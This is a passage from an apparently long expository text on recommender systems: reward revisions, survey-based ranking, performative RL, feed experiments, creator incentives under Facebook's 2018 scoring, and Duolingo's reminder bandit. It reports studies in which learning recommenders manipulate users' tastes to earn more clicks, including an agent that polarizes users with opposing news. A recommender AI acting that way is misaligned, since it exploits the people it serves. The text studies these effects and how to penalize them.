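When the company's goals change, engineers have to change the reward. Kuaishou found that OneRec showed too many videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and cut up other material. The model had been optimizing its reward correctly, but the reward had not included the goal of limiting these videos. The company then reduced the reward for them whenever their share passed a chosen limit. Exposure of these videos fell by 9.59 percent, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. Engineers may also have to update such a correction as creators respond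 to it.

### Asking viewers what they want

The live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou lasted from several days to three weeks and mainly measured viewing, which does not show whether people were glad to have watched.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes an attempt to correct this kind of measure for short videos on Facebook. Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. The answers showed that Meta's earlier rules for identifying a person's interests were right about only 48.3 percent of the videos they counted as matches.

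Like YouTube, Meta trained a model to predict how viewers who did not take the survey would have answered. The model uses the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. Precision rose to 63.2 percent, and the share of true matches the model found rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. Meta added the predicted answer to the formula that ranks videos. A high score gives a video a modest boost, and a low score moves it down.

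The ranking model learns by supervised prediction, but its formula plays the same role as a reward, and Meta revised the formula in response to the survey. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) similarly uses plentiful data on behavior to learn a ranking that agrees with a much smaller number of questionnaire answers.

In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent. These ratings are more direct evidence of viewers' opinions than watch time alone, but the survey covers only interests. A person who keeps watching alarming news late at night could truthfully say that it matches their interests and still wish they had gone to bed. Total engagement also rose by 5.2 percent, so Meta did not have to choose between engagement and better survey answers.

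## How recommendations change what users want

A survey measures what viewers want when they answer it, but a platform's earlier recommendations may have helped form those wants. A recommender can raise its reward by finding videos that suit a person's tastes, or by changing those tastes so they are easier to satisfy.

### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose a video app gets 0.5 clicks per round by showing videos that match a user's current taste. If it shows celebrity gossip instead, it gets only 0.3 clicks in the first round, but the gossip changes the user's taste and gets 0.9 clicks in every later round.

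| Videos shown | First round | Each later round | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present taste | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

A learner that counts only the current round never chooses gossip, because gossip earns 0.3 clicks in that round and the alternative earns 0.5. A learner that plans over ten rounds chooses gossip because changing the user brings more clicks later. Planning over two rounds is enough for gossip to come out ahead (1.2 clicks against 1.0), and over an infinite horizon it earns more whenever the discount factor is above one third. The app can learn to manipulate people without being programmed to, as long as it occasionally tries gossip and credits it with the later clicks.

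Real recommenders have this incentive only if their recommendations change people's tastes and the new tastes earn more reward. The best-known simulations assume both.

### Incentives that a training method can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future data, for example by changing who uses a service or what they like. The paper calls an incentive to do this *hidden* if the learner does not act on it. Engineers can try to hide the incentive by training the learner only on immediate reward.

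The researchers tested whether this works by having an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should always defect, and ordinary policy-gradient learners did.

The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. No learner took future rewards into account, but learners that had cooperated earlier scored better, so the selection step copied them. Even without a selection step, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate when it was collecting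 the reward for having cooperated.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site whose recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article a user will click. In this simulation, showing an article always raises the user's interest in its topic, and users return more often if the top article interests them. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

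The simulation shows that a new training method can increase changes in users' tastes while the objective stays the same. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, and the results depended on the audience changing faster than individual interests. Because the researchers built the changes in taste into the simulation, it can't show that news readers behave this way.

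### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a learner that plans ahead. They compare it with a learner given the same training in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. By their definition, the first learner exploits *user tampering* if the two would recommend different things in at least one situation.

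Their simulated agent makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. It uses Q-learning and observes only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds.

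The result depends on the assumption that left-wing and right-wing users become more likely to click articles from their own side after seeing one from the opposing side, up to a limit of 75 percent. If each opposing article raised that chance by a tenth of its current value, seven right-wing articles would take the strong-left user from 40 percent to the limit. If the agent then switched to left-wing articles, the expected total would be about 18 clicks, compared with 12 if it showed left-wing articles throughout.

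The trained agent found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles for the next quarter and mainly left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not react to opposing articles in the simulation, and the agent showed them the articles they already preferred.

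A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for ten rounds and then staying with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that an agent can do well without tampering. The random rounds weaken this evidence, because they include about three opposing articles, which polarize the user by accident.

### Predicting and penalizing changes in taste

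Ideally, a platform would find out how a recommender changes what users want before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate this from stored data. They train a model on the lists users saw and the items they picked, then use it to simulate how the same users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. The method needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, because nobody can observe tastes directly.

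The researchers then score the chosen items by the user's current tastes, by the user's initial tastes, and by the tastes the user would have developed through "natural" shifts, which they define as those that occur with random recommendations. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of the three scores, so it gains less from items that appeal only to tastes it has created.

The idea was tested on simulated users who partly adapt their tastes to what they expect the feed to offer. In two regions of the space of possible tastes, users also choose less randomly, which lets a recommender earn more engagement. The table gives total scores over a session.

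| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users' tastes until they liked its choices. Those choices had no value according to the users' initial tastes. The one-step recommender also changed users' tastes, but less. Carroll and colleagues say the penalty reduced engagement slightly, but engagement was 30 percent lower than with the ordinary long-horizon recommender, which would be a substantial loss for a company that sells advertising.

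In that test, the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, but a real platform would have to use a learned model of its users. When the researchers trained the recommenders on such a model, the penalized one still had a far higher total on the three scores (15.52 against 3.36). But the model estimated the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17 instead of 3.36, so a platform relying on that estimate would have underestimated the damage. The researchers also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may lack this property.

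### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) presents a general theory of policies that change their own environment. In it, the transition function $P_\pi$ and the reward function $R_\pi$ of a Markov decision process depend on the deployed policy $\pi$. This suits a recommender that changes users' tastes but does not include those tastes in its state.

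Let $V(\pi, \pi')$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn in the environment created by policy $\pi'$. A policy $\pi_S$ is *performatively stable* if no other policy would do better in the environment that $\pi_S$ has created. A policy $\pi_P$ is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most once its own effects are counted:

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \pi_S), \qquad \pi_P \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \pi)$$

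An example adapted from Mandal and colleagues shows the difference. An app shows news a share $\theta$ of the time and comedy the rest. As the share of news rises, users like comedy more and news less, so a news clip gets a reward of $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ and a comedy clip gets $0.5 + 0.2\theta$. Showing only comedy gives a reward of 0.5 per clip, and this policy is stable because news would also get 0.5. Showing 25 percent news gives 0.45 for news and 0.55 for comedy, or 0.525 on average, which is the highest possible. Yet engineers who retrained the policy on this data would see that comedy gets a higher reward, drop the news and lose the benefit.

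Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner pays a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The weight $\lambda$ of the penalty must satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond to a change in behavior. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, $\epsilon_r$ = 0.01 and fixed transitions, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 76,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would swamp it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining may settle with a much smaller penalty.

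Later work relaxed parts of this result:

- Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extended it to large problems in which a limited set of features describes the states and actions.
- Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first efficient method that converges to an optimal policy instead of a merely stable one. It estimates how reward changes when the policy changes slightly, including the environment's response. The guarantee requires a smooth response, regular visits to every state and a penalty that is strong relative to the response.
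- Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the smoothness condition by letting the learner draw a policy at random from a set at the start of each episode. Such a mixture can always reach *local* stability, where no small adjustment to the policies would help.

A locally stable mixture may still do much worse than some very different policy. Global stability rules this out, but Mandal could guarantee it only to within a gap of at most order $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $\epsilon_P$ limits how far transitions can differ between policies. He also proved that no algorithm learning only from the episodes it runs can guarantee a gap below order $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon_P$ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the upper bound is 9 and the lower bound is 0.09, out of a maximum total reward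 of 10.

Neither repeated retraining nor an optimal policy is necessarily good for users. Retraining can settle on a taste that the platform itself created, because the new data come from users who now like what they are shown. An optimal policy accounts for its effects on people, but it will still recommend gossip if the reward is clicks.

### What feed experiments have found

Audits of real platforms are less alarming than the simulations. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. It also describes a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one made people use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

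Gauthier's team ran their own experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid 4,965 US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Within that group, those who switched to the algorithm differed from those who did not:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm |
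|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Engagement also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations, but party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This could also explain why the 2020 experiment found no effect, since it only removed the algorithm. However, the people who changed had been using the chronological feed and may differ from the majority who had not.

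In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them up or down. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. For the version published in *Science* in 2025, Northeastern University reports a change of about 2 points in each direction. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

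A longer experiment changed the feeds of nearly ten thousand volunteers on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes some of the alternatives, including one that added relevant news and another that favored political posts likely to interest both parties. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations on average, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported more negative experiences on social media. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

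These experiments show that a feed can change people's attitudes, usually slightly. They did not test whether a reinforcement learner would discover and exploit such changes. Piccardi's team applied a fixed rule, and Gauthier's team compared X's algorithm with chronological order but did not test how X had trained it.

There is also little evidence so far that the changed attitudes would earn a platform more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement in either direction, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. They also note that field experiments that showed people more content from the opposing party have found both increases and decreases in polarization, so the rule behind Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation holds at best some of the time. On X, engagement rose along with the change in opinions, but people may have found the algorithmic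 feed more interesting.

### Which changes are illegitimate

Any recommender that shows people something new will change some tastes, and people often welcome the change. Researchers disagree about how to separate acceptable influence from manipulation.

Krueger and colleagues focus on the system's incentives. They would remove the reward for changing people but would not add one for keeping people the same, because they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. On this view, a recommender that narrows someone's interests by accident has not manipulated them, though the person may be no better off than if it had.

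Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition also depends on why the system acts, and it covers some harmless cases. A music app that plays unfamiliar jazz because it has learned that listeners come to love it would count as tampering. The definition covers influence used to increase the system's reward, whether or not that influence is bad for the person.

Carroll and colleagues judge recommendations by their outcome, measuring how far a person's tastes have moved from a trusted baseline. They acknowledge that their baselines are incomplete and will penalize some harmless changes. Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline. If most of the videos on a platform are gossip, a random feed will mostly show gossip, and a growing taste for it will count as natural.

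When recommendations change a user's taste, click data cannot show whether to judge the recommendations by the old taste or the new one. Asking the user may not settle this either, because the answer can depend on when someone asks. In the gossip example, the user clicks 8.4 times in ten rounds with the new taste. With the old taste, the user would have clicked on the same videos 3.0 times, fewer than the 5.0 clicks from videos chosen to match that taste.

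### Short horizons and penalties

A recommender trained only on immediate clicks has no incentive to give up clicks now to change what a user wants later. Carroll's one-step recommender still changed what users wanted, and Krueger's experiments show that selection among learners can restore the incentive. A company makes a similar selection when it trains recommenders on immediate clicks, then keeps whichever version retains users longest in a month-long test. Krueger's team tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. Rotation largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation.

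A system with a short horizon also loses the benefits of planning. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which the part of the system that represents the user does not use reinforcement learning, while parts that represent other interests, such as creators', can plan ahead.

Penalties allow planning, but their effect depends on the chosen weights. Suppose the user in the gossip example would have kept the old taste under random recommendations. With Carroll's equal weights, serving the old taste scores 5.0 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 15.0 and gossip scores 8.4 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 14.4, so the penalty narrowly prevents the change. If gossip later earned 0.97 clicks a round instead of 0.9, the recommender would choose it again.

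A penalty based on old tastes can also keep people from getting recommendations that match their new interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the system. A recommender that relies on an outdated model of that user would keep showing them too little political content.

### Stated preferences and user controls

Asking users what they want takes less guesswork than inferring it from their clicks. But Krueger and colleagues point out that a system trained on human feedback can also improve its score by changing the people who give the feedback. For example, if its recommendations lead a user to love gossip, that user will rate gossip highly in a survey.

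User controls let people object before or while recommendations change what they want. On October 13, 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that use a language model to interpret requests in users' own words. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, reports that recommendations can change within a session, but that Meta combines the requests with its existing signals. If someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one to the end, it is unclear which will affect recommendations more. TikTok's topic controls reduce how much of a subject people see but don't remove it.

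Trattner argues that an explicit pause on a topic should last for its stated period, whatever the user watches in the meantime, and that platforms should explain what they will show instead. He also wants tests of whether excluded topics come back early. Such tests would show whether a control works as stated, but not whether it reduces polarization or improves users' mental health.

Resetting a feed may not undo earlier influence. Instagram's reset lets people keep the accounts they follow, and on X those accounts partly explained why the algorithm's effect seemed to last. Controls also depend on people noticing a change. In Piccardi's experiment, 74 percent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

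## How creators adapt to a ranking rule

A recommender can change what creators make as well as what viewers want, so a rule that ranks existing posts well may lead creators to make worse ones. The best-documented case is Facebook's change to its News Feed in January 2018.

### What Facebook's new score rewarded

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed, announced that Facebook would favor posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family, and warned that publishers and businesses might lose reach. Facebook's stated reason was research suggesting that passively watching videos is worse for well-being than interacting with others. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second reason in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people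 would eventually stop using Facebook.

The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions" and gave points for each kind of response:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a pet photo with 1,000 likes and 10 significant comments would score 1,300. A post that starts an argument and gets 200 likes, 100 angry reactions and 100 significant comments would score 3,700, despite drawing fewer than half as many responses.

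Facebook's software predicted how people would respond, but staff decided how much weight to give each response, watched the results and revised the formula. The organization did the repeated optimization, rather than an agent trained end to end by reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues call the general practice "human-driven RL".

### How publishers and parties responded

In fall 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have counted as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti said staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed also had a commercial reason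 to object, since its traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of the year.

Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of negative posts in its output from 50 to 80 percent. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

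These reports are good evidence of why people changed their posts, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking rule changed politics. Insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43 percent in 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers an outside study of US party pages, whose researchers said that without seeing the algorithm they could not establish what caused a shift in late 2018.

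### What Facebook found and changed

The change achieved part of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as expected, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

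The researchers then focused on a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares along a chain of reshares. Reducing its influence on civic and health posts limited false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version of the change but would not launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

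Facebook staff also revised the emoji weights. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing the article, says that Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. Facebook had earlier tried halving the scores of bad posts, but this often failed because some scores were as high as a billion.

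Facebook disputed the broader criticism. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits. His reply does not discuss the 2018 weights.

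### A game between two creators

Researchers model this kind of adaptation as a game in which creators choose content and the platform allocates exposure. Suppose 60 viewers want comedy and 40 want science, and the platform shows viewers only the topic they want. Each of two creators picks one topic. If both pick the same one, they share its viewers equally. Each cell gives the audience of creator A, then that of creator B:

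| | B makes comedy | B makes science |
|---|---|---|
| A makes comedy | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| A makes science | 40, 60 | 20, 20 |

Suppose two creators each choose between comedy and science, and there are 60 comedy fans and 40 science fans. If both make comedy, each gets an audience of 30, and either can raise that to 40 by switching to science. The creators therefore specialize, and neither then gains by switching. With 70 comedy fans and 30 science fans, both make comedy, because sharing the comedy audience gives each creator 35 fans while switching to science would give only 30. This leaves the science fans with nothing. In this example, both creators choose the larger topic whenever its audience is more than twice the size of the other.

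A ranking rule can cause crowding even if tastes stay the same. If the platform showed each of the original 60 comedy fans two clips and each science fan one, two comedy creators would get 60 views each, and neither would switch to science for 40 views.

With three topics, the creators may never settle. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, constructed such a case. Here is a version with numbers for how much each of three viewers likes each topic:

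| Topic | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sport | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cooking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the platform always shows each viewer the best match, a creator making sport gets two of the three viewers when competing against comedy, one making cooking gets two against sport, and one making comedy gets two against cooking. No fixed pair of topics is stable, because at least one of the two creators can always gain by switching. The game still has an equilibrium in which creators pick topics at random.

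Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that no rule can always show something, always allow a stable outcome, and meet their fairness conditions, one of which is that better matches are more likely to appear. They proposed a rule that sometimes shows nothing. If a viewer likes two videos by amounts $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is the smaller, the platform shows the weaker video with probability $a/2$ and the stronger one with probability $b - a/2$. In the example, creators with different topics expect 1.15 viewers each under this rule, while creators with the same topic expect 0.7 each, so specializing is stable. But the platform leaves 23 percent of its slots empty, which few companies would accept.

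### Exploration, costs and specialization

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, studied how randomness in recommendations affects creators. In their model, the chance that a viewer sees creator $i$'s item depends on its score $x_i$ and a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

If one of two items scores 0.5 higher, it gets 99 percent of the exposure at a temperature of 0.1 but only 62 percent at a temperature of 1. At low temperatures, the creator who best suits a niche gets nearly all of its attention, so creators specialize, or may keep changing their content without settling. At high temperatures, a close match gets little extra exposure, and creators do better with content that appeals moderately to everyone. Raising the temperature to help niche creators could therefore discourage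 niche content.

Hron and colleagues saw this crowding in simulations with 10 or 100 creators, using audiences based on film and music ratings. The theory assumes that creators know the rule and fully control how the system represents their work. Real creators can only approximate this knowledge and control by trial and error.

Production costs also affect whether creators specialize. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), making an item of overall quality $q$ costs $q^\beta$. Suppose two audiences have unrelated tastes. An item with a quality of 1 for both has an overall quality of $\sqrt{2}$, so it costs $2^{\beta/2}$, while two separate items would cost 1 each. When $\beta$ is 4, the combined item costs 4, twice as much as the two separate items together. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that all creators can settle on one genre in this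 case only if $\beta$ is at most 2. Creators who share one genre compete until their profits are zero, whereas specialization can leave them with a profit.

Competition between creators need not hurt viewers much. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) proves an upper limit on the share of viewers' welfare that this competition can destroy. The limit is small if the platform shows enough relevant items and viewers' choices are partly random. The proof assumes that the platform ranks by relevance to viewers, so it does not guarantee the same limit when the ranking score favors content that provokes arguments.

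### Paying creators and keeping them

A platform can also change creators' rewards deliberately. Suppose a niche creator will leave unless at least 10 people a week see their videos. Eight viewers would get a satisfaction of 1.0 from the videos and 0.2 from anything else. A recommender that maximizes only the current week's satisfaction shows the videos to those eight, and the creator leaves. Showing them to two more people, who get 0.8 instead of 1.0, lowers total satisfaction by 0.4 a week but prevents a loss of 6.4 in every later week.

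Hron and colleagues describe a 2020 model by Mladenov and others in which creators leave if they get too little exposure. In a 2021 simulation study, Zhan and others design recommenders to serve both users and creators.

Live experiments have also tested rewards for creators. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) adds a term for creators' benefit to a feed's ranking score. Replacing a simple version of this term with a learned one increased by 4.9 percent the number of people whose public posts got a timely response, with small gains for viewers. A first reply probably matters more to someone with ten followers than to a celebrity, so such a term should favor less popular creators.

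*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) attributes poor outcomes mainly to creators knowing less than the platform about what viewers want. A three-week experiment designed to address this gap on a large short-video platform increased engagement and content diversity.

Recent theoretical work compares exposure with cash as rewards for creators. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models a new creator who decides how much to invest in quality, knowing that the platform will adjust exposure as results come in. The creator's incentive to invest depends on how much extra exposure better work would eventually bring. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) derives a rule under which the platform rewards a creator with exposure alone up to a threshold and pays any further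 reward in money. Neither result measures how real creators behave.

Rewards are harder to design when creators' work overlaps. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) includes a case where a creator should make an effort if a rival makes none, but stop if the rival starts, because the effort would then also improve the rival's content.

### Items with their own agents

Some recent recommenders use a language model to represent each item. In *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), these models write a different promotion for each user. For example, a CD player's promotion might stress sound quality to a musician and ease of use to an older person. Another language model, standing in for the user, scores the items. The platform then reranks them to balance relevance, the items' expected clicks and fair exposure.

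The tests used four public datasets and no live users. Personalized promotion raised the share of top-ranked exposure by 43.6 percent among items that had received no exposure in training. Limiting promotions to facts in the catalog cut the rate of strong exaggeration to 0.5 percent on one dataset and 2.0 percent on another, while keeping about 90 percent of the gain in accuracy.

Gong and colleagues did not let items bid for exposure, because they expected items to inflate their claims. The language models in the experiment also stayed fixed and had no reward of their own to maximize. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if creators trained their own agents to win an audience.

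Other simulations model creators directly. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated YouTube in which language models play both users and creators. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) uses a simulated platform to study whether AI advice could lead many creators to follow the same "best practice" and destabilize trends. Such simulations can cover long periods, but the simulated creators may not respond to incentives as people do.

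### Why a small test can miss the response

Companies usually try a new ranking rule on a small share of users first. Suppose a publisher can write a calm post or an angry one, and would get these audiences if the rule applied to everyone:

| Ranking rule | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| New | 60,000 | 150,000 |

If 1 percent of users get the new rule, a calm post reaches 99,600 people and an angry one 80,700. The publisher therefore keeps writing calm posts, and the test measures how the new rule ranks those. Angry posts reach more people than calm ones only once about 18 percent of users have the new rule, and after a full launch they reach two and a half times as many. Even if publishers changed their posts during the test, users in both groups would see the angrier posts, so comparing the groups would still miss much of the effect.

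Creators also need time to notice a change and make different content. A switchback test like Lyft's would not help, because creators can't change their output every few hours.

Interference between groups distorts ordinary A/B tests of ranking rules, as it does in ride-hailing. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains that clicks from users with the new rule change the performance data that determine what everyone else sees. If the test assigns creators rather than users to groups, both groups still compete for the same viewers, much as riders compete for drivers.

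Some platforms therefore divide both viewers and creators, so that viewers in the test see only creators in the test. The new rule then applies to everyone who can still see these creators' work, so their incentives are closer to those of a full launch. However, viewers have less to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap in *The Price of Isolation* by running the same ranking rule in every group. When a group had 10 percent of viewers, cutting its share of creators from 70 to 10 percent reduced viewing of new, unconnected content by 12.3 percent. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

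A larger platform may not solve this problem. If a few videos suit a viewer far better than all the others, keeping a fraction $p$ of creators reduces the expected quality of the best match by roughly $1 - p^{1/\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means the best matches stand out more. When $\alpha = 10$, keeping a tenth of the creators causes a loss of about 21 percent, regardless of catalog size. Shen and colleagues recommend estimating this loss before an experiment and using another design if it is too high.

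Hron and colleagues propose simulating creators' responses before launch. In their trial on film ratings, a more detailed model of users' tastes gave creators a stronger incentive to make content for men, who were 71 percent of the users. They caution against treating such predictions as definitive, partly because outside researchers rarely get the data to check them on real platforms.

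## Practice reminders at Duolingo

The language-learning app Duolingo, which passed 50 million daily users in 2025 according to PYMNTS's *Duolingo Bets on User Growth to Outpace AI Disruption*, sends learners daily reminders to practice. It picks the wording from a pool of prewritten templates. Learners can tire of a reminder after seeing it a few times. Each template becomes somewhat less effective when a learner sees it and recovers after a rest, so the agent choosing the templates changes its environment every time it acts.

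*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2018) cites a health program whose first email reminder succeeded 28 percent of the time and whose fifth succeeded 18 percent.

### Why an ordinary bandit is a poor fit

Duolingo used to pick reminder templates at random. *Hi, it's Duo*, a company blog post from 2020, explains that engineers wanted a bandit algorithm that would learn which templates work best, but ordinary bandit algorithms find the best option and keep using it. This approach is unsuitable when an option becomes less effective with repetition.

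In principle, the state could include the number of days since the learner last saw each template, just as the state in the toy video app records whether a viewer is tired. But with 20 templates and a range of 0 to 60 days for each, there would be more than $10^{35}$ states.

*A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes the simpler method that Duolingo adopted. Duolingo's templates are *sleeping* actions, which are sometimes unavailable, and *recovering* actions, which give less reward just after use and more after a rest. The reward is 1 if the learner completes a lesson within two hours of the reminder and 0 otherwise.

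### Scoring templates that only some learners can get

Some templates make sense only for learners who have bet on keeping a streak (a run of consecutive days with a lesson), and some can go out only on Mondays. This makes a simple comparison of success rates misleading, because people with long streaks usually do their lesson whatever the reminder says. Suppose the rates of lesson completion are as follows:

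| Learners | General template | Streak template |
|---|---|---|
| Long streak (20% of learners) | 40% | 39% |
| Everyone else (80%) | 10% | Not available |
| Average among recipients | 16% | 39% |

The streak template looks more than twice as good, although it does slightly worse with the people who can receive it. Yancey and Settles therefore compare each template only with the alternatives for the same kind of learner:

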